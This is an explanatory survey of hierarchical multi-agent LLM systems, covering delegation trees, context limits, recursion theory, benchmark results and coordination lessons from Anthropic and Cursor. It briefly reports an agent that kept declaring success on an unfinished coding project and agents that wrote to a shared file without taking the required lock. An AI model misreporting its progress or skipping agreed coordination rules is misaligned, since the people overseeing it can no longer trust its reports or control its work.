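# Coordination, credit assignment and verification in hierarchical multi-agent LLM systems

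## Agents that manage other agents

In a hierarchical multi-agent system, some AI agents divide a task into parts and assign them to other agents, which carry them out and report back. Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that takes in text and generates more text. Developers use these systems for tasks that a single agent struggles with, such as moving a large codebase to a new framework or researching a question across many web pages. In some systems, an agent that receives a task from a manager also manages other agents, so the work forms a tree several levels deep.

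Early systems fixed each agent's role and the lines of communication in advance. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) traces a shift from these fixed teams to ones that a model assembles during the run.

### Agents, harnesses and context windows

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program or searching the web, sees the result and chooses the next action, until it finishes the task or needs a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of filing receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense. If the company's system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent has no script to follow. It might ask permission to look up the expense policy, read it and continue with a revised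 plan.

Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs this loop. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains the mechanics. The model keeps no record of earlier turns, so at every turn the harness sends it the instructions, the descriptions of its tools, all its past actions and any new input. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user to approve it, and adds the result to the record. With several agents, the harness also starts them, carries messages between them and enforces limits. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) uses the term more broadly, counting the model as one component of the harness. Limiting the term to the software around the model makes it easier to distinguish a model's bad decision from a fault in that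 software.

Everything the harness sends must fit in the model's context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text the model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As of September 2026, several recent Claude models had a window of 1 million tokens, according to Morph's *Claude Context Window Size* (2026).

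### What goes wrong with one agent

Suppose an online shop is switching payment providers. It has to change the code that handles checkout, refunds and the provider's notices of successful and failed payments. It also has to move customers' saved cards, payment history and monthly subscriptions. One capable agent could attempt all of it, and for a small shop that may well be the right choice. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* advises developers to start with the simplest design and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome.

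In a large shop, though, the record that the harness sends gets long. If each of the six pieces takes 50,000 tokens of reading code, running tests and looking through records, the agent starts the last piece with 250,000 tokens of history about the other five. That may still fit, but models recall the contents of a long context less accurately, an effect that researchers call context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives two reasons for it. The architecture of these models relates every token to every other, so $n$ tokens make $n^2$ relationships to capture, and ten times the text makes a hundred times as many. Models also tend to see more short texts than long ones in training. The decline is gradual. A harness can shorten the history through compaction, in which the model summarizes it and starts again from the summary, but the summary may omit a detail that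 turns out to matter later.

A single agent can also lose track of its work. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's account of work at the code-editor company Cursor, describes an agent that did so on a large programming project and kept declaring success when it was far from finished. A single agent can also be slow, because it mostly works through its pieces in order. If each of the six pieces takes an hour, the move takes six hours, even though the refund code doesn't need to wait for the subscriptions.

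Delegation partly addresses all of these problems. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty et al., 2026) lists the benefits of passing parts of a task to new agents: each new agent starts with a fresh context window, each faces a smaller problem, and independent parts can run at the same time. According to Anthropic's guide to context engineering, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens on its part of the work, then often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

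If six agents each use 50,000 tokens and write a 1,500-token report, their manager receives 9,000 of the 300,000 tokens they produce. The work takes one hour instead of six, plus the time for planning and combining. But the manager doesn't see the other 291,000 tokens, so if an agent leaves something important out of its report, the manager probably won't notice unless it checks the agent's work directly.

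### The parts of a hierarchy

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, delegates the parts and combines the results. A worker carries out its task without delegating any of it. A sub-orchestrator is an orchestrator that received its task from another orchestrator. Workers and sub-orchestrators are both called subagents, since they got their tasks from another agent.

When an agent delegates, the brief is everything it passes down, both instructions and material, and the handoff is whatever comes back up, whether a report or a finished product. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for the programming agent Claude Code, describes subagents that normally start without the conversation so far and without the files that the main agent has already read. A subagent works from a task message that the main agent wrote, usually along with the project's standing instructions.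 It therefore has to rediscover or guess anything the main agent knows but does not write down.

The execution tree is the record of which agent delegated to which in one run, with the original task at the root. An agent's depth is the number of delegations between it and the root, so the root itself has depth 0. For the payment move, the tree could look like this:

| Agent | Depth | Task comes from | Task |
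|---|---|---|---|
| Root orchestrator | 0 | Shop owner | Move the shop to the new provider |
| Code sub-orchestrator | 1 | Root | Change the program code |
| Checkout worker | 2 | Code sub-orchestrator | Take payments through the new provider |
| Refunds worker | 2 | Code sub-orchestrator | Send refunds through the new provider |
| Notices worker | 2 | Code sub-orchestrator | Handle notices of successful and failed payments |
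| Records sub-orchestrator | 1 | Root | Move the customer records |
| Cards worker | 2 | Records sub-orchestrator | Transfer saved cards |
| History worker | 2 | Records sub-orchestrator | Convert the history of past payments |
| Subscriptions worker | 2 | Records sub-orchestrator | Move monthly subscriptions |

If a root agent manages two sub-orchestrators and each of those manages three workers, the system has nine agents and eight delegations. With handoffs of 1,500 tokens, each sub-orchestrator reads 4,500 tokens from its workers, and the root reads 3,000 from the two sub-orchestrators. Lin describes a similar structure in Cursor's coding system, which has a root planner, subplanners and workers.

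The number of agents in such a tree grows quickly with depth. The agent harness OpenClaw lets each agent have five active subagents by default, and a tree of depth 2 with five subagents under every orchestrator has 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents. Harnesses therefore tend to limit depth as well. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation. It normally withholds the delegation tool from agents in the bottom layer, so they act as workers even when their tasks are worth splitting.

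### Other ways to arrange the work

The arrangement most similar to a hierarchy is a single agent calling tools. A tool such as the shop's test suite follows a fixed procedure and returns its output, whereas a subagent is a model running in a loop that interprets its brief and chooses its own steps. The two can look identical to the agent making the call. In the system of Gandhi and colleagues, an agent delegates by calling a Python function, which returns whatever the new agent produced.

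In a fixed pipeline, the developer sets the steps before the run. One model call plans the payment move, the next writes the code and a third reviews it, each working from the previous call's output, perhaps with an ordinary software check in between. If the code-writing step finds a thousand customers with duplicate accounts, the pipeline has no step for the extra work unless the developer anticipated it. A developer can also split a task into fixed parts and run them in parallel, which looks like an orchestrator with workers on a diagram. Anthropic distinguishes the two by flexibility, since an orchestrator chooses the parts after seeing the particular task.

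Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a team with no manager, in which agents of equal status each checked a shared file, claimed a task and updated their entry. Six equal agents could divide up the payment move this way, but none of them would be responsible for the whole move.

In a debate, several agents argue over the same question instead of working on separate parts of a task. For example, they might argue over whether to switch all customers on a single night or in stages. A vote or another agent then settles the question.

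Zhang lists six recurring patterns and notes that production systems typically combine two or three. The payment hierarchy, for example, could hold a debate about timing at the root and run a small pipeline under one of its workers. Papers also use similar names for different patterns. In Zhang's list, a parallel swarm is a group of near-identical agents that run at once, whereas Gao and colleagues define an "Agent Swarm" as a hierarchy in which one orchestrator creates its subagents during the run. An example of the latter is the Agent Swarm that the Chinese company Moonshot built on its Kimi models.

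### One run, from brief to result

Zhang breaks an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which agent to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. The payment move requires all five decisions.

The shop owner gives the root a short instruction to switch to the new provider without losing orders or charging anyone twice. The root first decides when to delegate. It reads the new provider's documentation itself because that is one short job. Changing the code and moving the records are large jobs that require mostly different reading, so the root delegates each to its own sub-orchestrator, which splits the job among three workers.

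Then comes the choice of agent. Where orchestrators create their subagents on the spot, this means specifying one. Gao and colleagues write the specification of subagent $i$ as

$$\phi_i = (r_i, m_i, \tau_i, c_i)$$

where $r_i$ describes its role, $m_i$ is the model it runs on, $\tau_i$ is the set of tools it may use and $c_i$ is its local context or task prompt. For the refunds worker, $r$ might be "programmer for refund code" and $m$ a fairly cheap model. The tools $\tau$ would cover editing code and running tests, with no access to the live customer database.

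The last item, $c$, is the brief. The code sub-orchestrator writes a decent one: make refunds go through the new provider, which counts amounts in cents; change only the refund files; finish when the refund tests pass; list any assumptions about the payment records. The history worker gets a worse brief. The root read in the documentation that the new provider counts in cents, and it put this in its brief for the code side but not in the one for the records side. So the records sub-orchestrator tells the history worker only to copy past payments into the new format.

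All six workers now run in parallel. The refunds worker assumes the payment history is in cents and writes code that sends amounts from it to the provider. The history worker copies the old amounts unchanged, in dollars. Each worker's own tests pass, and each handoff reports success.

The sub-orchestrators combine their workers' results and pass two handoffs to the root, which has to decide how to put them together. The history records a customer's $20 payment as 20, but the provider takes amounts in cents, so when the refund code sends 20, the customer gets back 20 cents. If the root only joins the two success reports, the shop goes live with this fault. The root can find the mismatch by comparing the assumptions in the two handoffs or by ordering a trial refund that uses both halves. It then sends a corrected brief to the records sub-orchestrator, which has the history worker convert the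 amounts to cents.

Finally, the root has to decide whether to stop. It could order another check of everything, which would use more resources, or accept the result as it is. In this run, it stops and reports to the owner once a trial purchase, refund and subscription renewal have all gone through.

### Four questions, and the terms of training

The 20-cent refund illustrates four problems that builders of these systems face. Coordination means dividing the move so that the six workers don't get in each other's way or build on conflicting assumptions. Synthesis means the orchestrator has to make one working shop out of handoffs that each look fine alone. Verification means deciding what should count as proof that a piece of work, or the whole move, is acceptable, given that each worker's own tests passed. Credit assignment means working out how much of the outcome is due to the refunds worker,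 to the history worker and to the root, whose brief left out the cents.

The credit question matters most when developers train agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its attempts turn out. Each complete run of the system on a task, called a rollout, receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which is a score for comparison. Training makes the choices in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the nine agents attempt the payment move four times on a test copy of the shop and earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Gandhi and colleagues use the average reward of the other rollouts as the baseline for each one. The successful rollout then has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1. Each failed one has a baseline of (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 and an advantage of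 −1/3. If every agent receives the advantage of its rollout, a checkout worker that did its job perfectly in a failed run gets the same −1/3 as the agent that caused the failure.

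## What another layer of management adds and costs

The payment move doesn't strictly need its two sub-orchestrators. A root that managed all six workers directly would read only 9,000 tokens of handoffs, and it would see the refunds worker's assumption about cents and the history worker's dollar amounts in the workers' own words. Extra layers become attractive with far more workers, but they have drawbacks that a flat team doesn't.

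### The arithmetic of depth

Suppose 100 workers each return a 1,000-token handoff. A lone orchestrator would have to read 100,000 tokens. If ten sub-orchestrators each manage ten workers and condense what they read into a 1,000-token handoff, each sub-orchestrator reads 10,000 tokens, and so does the root orchestrator. With one more such layer, the tree has 1,000 workers and still no agent reads more than about 10,000 tokens of handoffs, whereas a lone orchestrator would have to read a million.

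Another layer of management loses more detail, because the sub-orchestrator summarizes handoffs that are already summaries of the workers' work. If an important detail survives each summary with probability 0.9, it reaches a lone orchestrator with probability 0.9 but reaches the root of a two-layer tree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A mismatch between two workers is even harder to catch, because a manager must receive both workers' details to notice it. In the payment move, the two workers who disagreed about cents report to different sub-orchestrators, so only the root could compare them. If the root managed the workers directly, both details would reach it with probability 0.81. With the sub-orchestrators in between, that probability falls to 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66. These figures assume that losses are independent. A brief that told every agent to pass on its assumptions about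 units would raise them a lot.

Instructions also lose content as they pass down the hierarchy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to this loss. If each delegation loses a share $\varepsilon$ of what the user wanted, $k$ delegations lose $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. At 3% per delegation, a chain of five loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, found losses of this kind in AI search. Delegation didn't consistently improve accuracy, and it could substantially reduce it on questions that depended on information the orchestrating model didn't have. The same model did much better when it used the tools itself. Recurring causes included the orchestrator distorting queries when it delegated them and information getting lost between agents.

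The extra layer uses more tokens but divides them among shorter contexts, which take less computation to process. The two-layer tree has eleven orchestrators instead of one, and together they read 110,000 tokens of handoffs instead of 100,000. The ten extra orchestrators also use tokens for instructions, plans and briefs. However, a 100,000-token context contains 10 billion pairs of tokens for the model to relate, whereas eleven 10,000-token contexts contain 1.1 billion.

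The harness also resends an agent's history at every step, so long runs get expensive. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) measures this by adding up the earlier steps resent at each step. For one agent taking 100 equally long steps, the total is 0 + 1 + ... + 99 = 4,950. For two agents taking 50 steps each, it is 2,450, plus at most 50 for the one result that the first agent passes to the second. The paper proves that such a split never raises the total, provided that only one result has to be passed on and the orchestrator knows in advance where to split the work. The proof leaves out compaction, which would also reduce the single agent's total.

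An extra layer can also shorten or lengthen waiting time. Suppose every brief takes 300 tokens and a model writes 50 tokens a second. A lone orchestrator spends ten minutes writing 100 briefs. In the two-layer tree, the root writes ten briefs in the first minute and the ten sub-orchestrators write ten each during the next, so all the workers have started after two minutes. (Lin gives a similar reason for Cursor's subplanners, which let planning run in parallel.) But the extra layer adds a delay when results return, because the root can't finish until every sub-orchestrator has received its workers' results and written its summary.

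### Why a bad split near the root is so costly

In the 100-worker tree, a worker's mistake directly affects one of the 100 parts, a sub-orchestrator's bad plan affects ten, and a bad plan from the root affects all of them. The agents below usually can't repair a bad split, because each has little information beyond its own brief. Suppose the root of the payment move had divided the work by country, although all countries share the same refund code. Each sub-orchestrator would have told its workers to rewrite that code for its own country. Even if every worker did its job perfectly and every test within a branch passed, the root would still end up with several incompatible versions of one file.

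*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) provides some evidence that this matters in practice. It analyzes failures in systems for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval, and traces their fragility mainly to the orchestrator. The orchestrator usually failed because it lost track of the overall logic during a long plan, not because it lacked capable tools.

### What recursion can do in theory

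*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) shows mathematically why a single agent may not be enough for some problems, even if it summarizes its own history very well. A developer might prefer such an agent to avoid the drawbacks of adding a layer of management.

Yang and colleagues' recursive model is a language model with two extra operations. A call pauses the current context and starts a copy of the model on a subtask, with a fresh context. A return ends the copy, discards its intermediate work and adds only its answer to the paused context. The copy can make calls of its own, so paused contexts form a stack, and the model processes only the active context on top. Since the paused contexts can sit in ordinary storage, the practical limit is the length of the longest context, which they call local space.

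Let $n$ be the length of the input and $S$ the local space, which must be at least $n$. The results then compare three ways of working:

| Method | Problems it can solve | If $S$ is polynomial in $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| One context that only grows | At most those that take about $S^2$ steps of computation | P (polynomial time) |
| One context with the best possible summarizing, or recursion to a fixed depth | Those that need about $S$ units of memory | PSPACE (polynomial memory) |
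| Recursion to unlimited depth | Those that take up to $2^{O(S)}$ steps | EXPTIME (exponential time) |

Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems in EXPTIME lie outside PSPACE. If so, deep recursion can solve those problems within a polynomial context, but no method of managing a single context can. Yang and colleagues also prove that more elaborate harnesses can't do better than simple calls and returns under the same limits on depth and local space.

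The proof works by recomputing values instead of storing them. Proofs like this one use a Turing machine, a simplified computer that changes one cell of a long tape at each step. What a cell holds after step $t$ depends only on what it and its two neighbors held after step $t-1$. So a call can find what one cell held after a given step by making three more calls about the step before, and so on back to the start. Besides the input, each call needs to store little more than a cell number and a step number, and these numbers are short. A computation of $2^{40}$ steps, over a trillion, needs step numbers of only about 40 binary digits.

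This saves context but takes an enormous amount of work. Going back 20 steps with three calls each time takes $3^{20}$ calls, about 3.5 billion, unless the system stores answers for reuse, which the basic model doesn't do. The stack may also have to be exponentially deep. The theorem allows all of this, since it limits neither depth nor total tokens. It also assumes that the model carries out every step correctly, and its proof supplies the split. Real models make mistakes, which multiply over many calls, and a real orchestrator has to find a good split itself. A subagent can still return a wrong answer, but Yang and colleagues reply that the return at least discards its faulty working, and that one long chain of reasoning is just as exposed to mistakes.

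The middle row of the table matters most to people who build agent systems, because a harness that caps depth at two or three layers allows only fixed-depth recursion. In theory, that is no more powerful than a single agent that summarizes well, so the theorem gives no reason to expect two layers to outperform one.

Yang and colleagues also trained small models to work recursively. In one experiment, they trained the same 3-million-parameter model in three formats to reproduce an exact solver's search through positions in 4×4 Go. On new positions, the recursive version reproduced 91.8% of the searches, against 73.4% for a single growing context and 71.0% for a context that the model could prune and summarize. The recursive version never needed more than 54 tokens in context, while the growing context reached 16,356. On searches longer than any in training, the recursive version got 38.5%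 right, against 1.0% for the growing context and 5.6% for the pruned one. It still made errors in most of these longer searches, even though the solver had demonstrated the correct splits during training.

### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses recursion to run existing models on very long inputs. In a Recursive Language Model (RLM), the harness stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and shows the model only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code to inspect the text, split it and call itself on the pieces.

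Given a thousand documents, for example, the model can write a short loop that sends each one to a new call with the same question and collects the answers in a list. An ordinary orchestrator would have to write a thousand briefs. The answers stay in the Python session, and only a shortened version of what the model prints enters its context. The model can therefore process inputs and produce outputs much longer than its context window.

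At depth 0, the model has the Python session but can't make calls. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary language model, which answers once and has no session of its own. From depth 2 on, the calls go to full RLMs that can split their pieces further, so this is where sub-orchestrators first appear. Zhang and colleagues tested two models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 (with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls) and the open model Qwen3-Coder. The scores are percentages:

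| Model and task | Without RLM | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
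| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

CodeQA contains questions about large codebases, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers are spread over several documents in a set of 1,000. The answer to an OOLONG question depends on nearly every line of the input, and to an OOLONG-Pairs question, on nearly every pair of lines.

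Much of the improvement requires no delegation. GPT-5 alone scores 0% on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents, which total at least 6 million tokens, don't fit in its context window. At depth 0, with no delegation, it scores 88%. The first layer of calls helps most on OOLONG, where it raises GPT-5's score from 36% to 56%.

Beyond depth 1, GPT-5 keeps improving on OOLONG-Pairs, from 58% to 76%, while the average cost per question rises only from 33 to 39 cents. That benchmark has just 20 questions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Qwen3-Coder gains a lot on BrowseComp-Plus but gets worse on the other three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the code it writes. Only the top-level model writes code at depth 1, but every call does at depth 2, and each faulty program can spoil the result of the call above it.

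Results in the same paper show how much the split matters. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of long problems made of interlocking parts, the newer GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as an RLM of depth 1, and 65.6% as the same RLM when the prompt included hints on how to split the problems. On the math problems, it solved 26.0% alone, 5.6% as an RLM without hints, and 32.0% with them. Both RLM runs used the same model and depth, and better splitting added 15 points overall, compared with 11.9 from introducing the calls.

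### Wang's test of a second layer

The first version of the RLM work used depth 1 and left deeper recursion for later. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reproduced it with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and added depth 2. Wang used OOLONG and an easier test called S-NIAH, in which the model has to find one phrase or number hidden in a long irrelevant text. The accuracies, in percent, were:

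| Model and task | Without RLM | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The second layer never helped and made runs much slower. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question on its own, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. Kimi reached 545.5 seconds at depth 2. Token use and cost jumped when Wang turned on recursion, but the second layer didn't always increase them further. DeepSeek's token use on S-NIAH fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, which Wang attributes to runs that crashed early or stalled in loops.

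The logs contain some strange failures. When Wang asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 once listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. Kimi sometimes returned a line of Python rather than an answer. On one OOLONG question, DeepSeek spent over twelve minutes writing out and rechecking its steps, then failed to answer in the required format.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so each question is worth five percentage points. Kimi's drop from 60 to 55% on OOLONG is one question, and DeepSeek's drop from 42.1 to 33.7% is less than two. DeepSeek's 0% without recursion is also misleading, because the model had found the answers but gave them in long explanations that the scoring didn't accept. The slowdown is too large to be chance, but part of it may come from the software, since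 the RLM code of Zhang and colleagues made its calls one after another.

Wang's results don't conflict with the theorem. Yang and colleagues show an advantage for unlimited depth, on problems that need exponentially long computations and with a model that makes no errors. S-NIAH requires finding one fact in one place, which both models could already do. OOLONG requires going through the entries once and tallying them, which a single layer of calls can do. On tasks like these, a second layer adds little and gives the model more chances to make mistakes. GPT-5's clearest gain from depth came on OOLONG-Pairs, where the work grows with the square of the input size. Training also matters, since Gandhi and colleagues did get gains beyond depth 1 from models they had trained to delegate.

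Agents that can choose their own depth stay much shallower than the depths in the theorem. In *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), the maximum depth per run averaged 2.9 over 14,148 runs, and only 12 runs went deeper than 10.

### Varying depth on a fixed budget

To isolate the effect of depth, an experiment should change only the number of layers and keep total computation the same. Yuan and colleagues come fairly close. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, they let trees of agents grow to depth 1, 2 or 3 while capping the number of agents at between two and six. The tasks were research reports and everyday assistant work.

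Depth 1 scored best on both benchmarks at every cap on the number of agents. With up to four agents, the score on the everyday tasks fell from 71.8 at depth 1 to 66.4 at depth 2 and 63.2 at depth 3, while the text the agents read rose from 185 million tokens to 261 million and then 272 million. On the research reports, the scores were 55.2, 54.9 and 52.2. The caps limited agents rather than tokens, but the deeper trees used more tokens, so a smaller token budget can't explain their lower scores.

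Yuan and colleagues explain the result by the structure of the tasks. They represent a run as a network that links each step to the earlier steps it depends on. A link is a bridge edge if removing it would split the network in two. Bridge edges are good places to delegate because only one result has to pass between the two parts. The everyday tasks had 2.8 bridge edges on average, enough for three or four parts, which four agents can already cover. Programming tasks had fewer. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a single agent scored 76.7 and four multi-agent methods scored between 67.5 and 75.5, so even the first layer of delegation didn't improve the score. Extra layers make most sense when an orchestrator has more handoffs than it can manage. These results don't test that case, because an orchestrator with five subagents can easily manage its handoffs.

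*An Exact Generate-Transform Decomposition of Small-LLM Team Scaling Across Orchestration Architectures* (Bertalanic and Fortuna, 2026) fixes the number of model calls instead. It compares eight designs in which all the agents work on the same problem, with up to 30 calls per problem. With 30 calls, a flat team has 29 workers and a manager. The tree has 22 workers, seven agents that each merge three answers, and a manager, so it makes seven fewer attempts at the problem than the flat team.

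No design was best across all models and tasks. At 30 calls, token use still ranged from 15,100 to 31,300 per problem, and both the flat team and the tree were among the four designs with the best trade-offs between accuracy and tokens. Managers often discarded correct answers, and in two designs they did so in more than a quarter of the cases where at least one worker was right. On the harder question sets, the best team only matched a single agent with room for longer reasoning, and it used 13.5 times as many tokens. All of these results come from small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger managers might discard fewer correct answers.

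Two other papers report that hierarchy helps, but neither isolates the effect of depth. In *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026), replacing the hierarchy with a single agent cut the success rate from about 0.84 to 0.25 and the average computation time from 173 to 140 seconds. This compares several agents with one, rather than a deep tree with a shallow one. In *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026), removing the manager level lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, but it also removed a gate that kept unneeded subagents switched off, which probably explains some of the loss.

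A manager can also make finished work worse. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compares a flat team with a team whose manager could send work back for revision. Both teams wrote reports on the same 43 products, with the same models in the same roles. The managed team's reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could", and each round of revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity, as rated by a panel of five models. The managed writers' first drafts did not measurably differ from the flat team's reports, which suggests that the revisions made the reports worse.

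### When a hierarchy is the cheapest choice

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *The Orchestrator Bottleneck*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, treat the choice of arrangement as an optimization problem. They derive the conditions under which each of three strategies has the lowest combined cost in money and time. The answer depends on how long the chains of dependent subtasks are, how many subtasks can run at once and how the agents' costs compare:

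- Delegating one subtask at a time is cheapest when the subtasks depend heavily on each other and each needs the results of the one before.
- Handing out all the subtasks at once is cheapest when there are many of them and few depend on others.
- A hierarchy is cheapest when the task falls into separate clusters, with dependencies inside each cluster but not between them. Each sub-orchestrator can then manage one cluster while the others run in parallel.

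In the payment move, the refund code and the payment history both depend on the unit of the amounts. That one link between the code cluster and the records cluster caused the 20-cent refund, although the move looks like the third case.

Paul and Nandy built a system that examines the dependencies between subtasks at the start of each request and then picks a delegation strategy. Compared with always delegating one subtask at a time, it cut costs by 28% for compliance reviews, 33% for document processing and 42% for sorting incident reports. According to *The Orchestrator Bottleneck*, quality fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show that hierarchies save money, since a system without the hierarchical option might have saved as much. On highly parallel tasks, delegating all subtasks at once was still the fastest strategy.

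Their most practical finding is that once orchestration took more than about 15% of all tokens, its overhead outweighed the benefit of better planning. If every agent uses the same number of tokens, the nine-agent payment tree is well over that threshold, because three of its nine agents (33%) are orchestrators. A tree with one root and six workers would be just under it, at 14%. The 100-worker tree is at about 10%, with 11 orchestrators among its 111 agents.

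## Dividing work and keeping agents out of each other's way

The 20-cent refund came from an overlooked link between two jobs. In 1994, Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities. If nothing depends on anything else, there is nothing to coordinate. Their survey drew on economics, computer science and the study of organizations, and it paired common kinds of dependency with ways to manage them. The payment move contains most of them:

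| Dependency | Example in the payment move | Ways to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and subtask | The six jobs have to add up to a complete move | Choosing goals, splitting the task |
| Shared resource | The checkout and refunds workers both need to edit one settings file | First come first served, priorities, a manager's decision, bidding |
| Prerequisite | The trial renewal can't run until the saved cards have moved | Sequencing, notification, tracking |
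| Usability | The refund code has to be able to use the amounts in the payment history | Common standards, asking the user of the result |
| Simultaneity | The old provider must stop charging subscribers when the new one starts | Scheduling, synchronization |

The usability dependency caused the 20-cent refund. A line about cents in both sub-orchestrators' briefs would have set a common standard and prevented it. The root could also have removed the dependency by giving the refund code and the payment history to the same worker. That worker would probably have noticed the mismatch, but would have needed two hours for jobs that two workers finish in one hour.

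### What a brief has to contain

A subagent often knows little beyond its brief, so the brief has to cover whatever the subagent's work depends on. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) gives an early account of this problem in practice. In that system, a lead agent plans the research, starts several subagents that search in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to start more. The engineers first let the lead agent write short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then explored the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

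The engineers concluded that each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. A brief for the chip question might read: "Find out why carmakers ran short of chips in 2021. Return a list of causes, each with a date and a source. Prefer company filings to news stories. Leave out current supply chains, which another agent is covering." The last sentence, the only one about other agents, prevents the duplicated search.

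The lead agent also needed guidance on how much work to put into a question. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so the engineers added rules to its prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Lin found at Cursor that numbers work better than adjectives. A planner told to generate "many tasks" produced only a few, but asking for 20 to 100 tasks changed its behavior markedly.

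On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The work can easily be split by company, but the single agent failed because it searched slowly, one step at a time.

In Anthropic's data, multi-agent systems also used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times). Anthropic thinks such teams work mainly because they use more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. We therefore can't tell from the 90.2% gain how much the division of labor contributed, because the single agent may have used fewer tokens. Anthropic also warned that teams were a poor fit for work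 with many dependencies between agents, which it said included most programming tasks.

### Cursor's browser, design by design

Cursor used agents for programming anyway, on a much larger scale. Lin's project there had them build a web browser called FastRender, and the team went through five ways of organizing them.

In the first setup, agents of equal rank shared a task file. An agent had to take a lock before writing to the file and release it afterwards. Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, or tried to take it when they already had it. Lin reports that some also wrote to the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three.

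If each agent has to hold the lock for a fraction $f$ of its working time, the team can't get more done than $1/f$ agents working freely. At $f = 0.05$, all 20 agents could in principle stay busy. A ceiling of three agents corresponds to $f = 1/3$, so agents were holding the lock for at least a third of the time they needed for a task.

The team then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust and had less overhead. But the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, which Lin attributes to the lack of hierarchy. Since no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole, work went on for long periods without much progress.

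The third design introduced roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor took charge of carrying it out and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. If 19 workers finish in ten minutes and one needs an hour, the workers spend 79% of their combined time waiting. (Anthropic's research system had the same weakness, since its lead agent waited for a whole batch of subagents before continuing.) The plan was also fixed at the start of each round, so agents that had gone in a bad direction couldn't change course until the next one.

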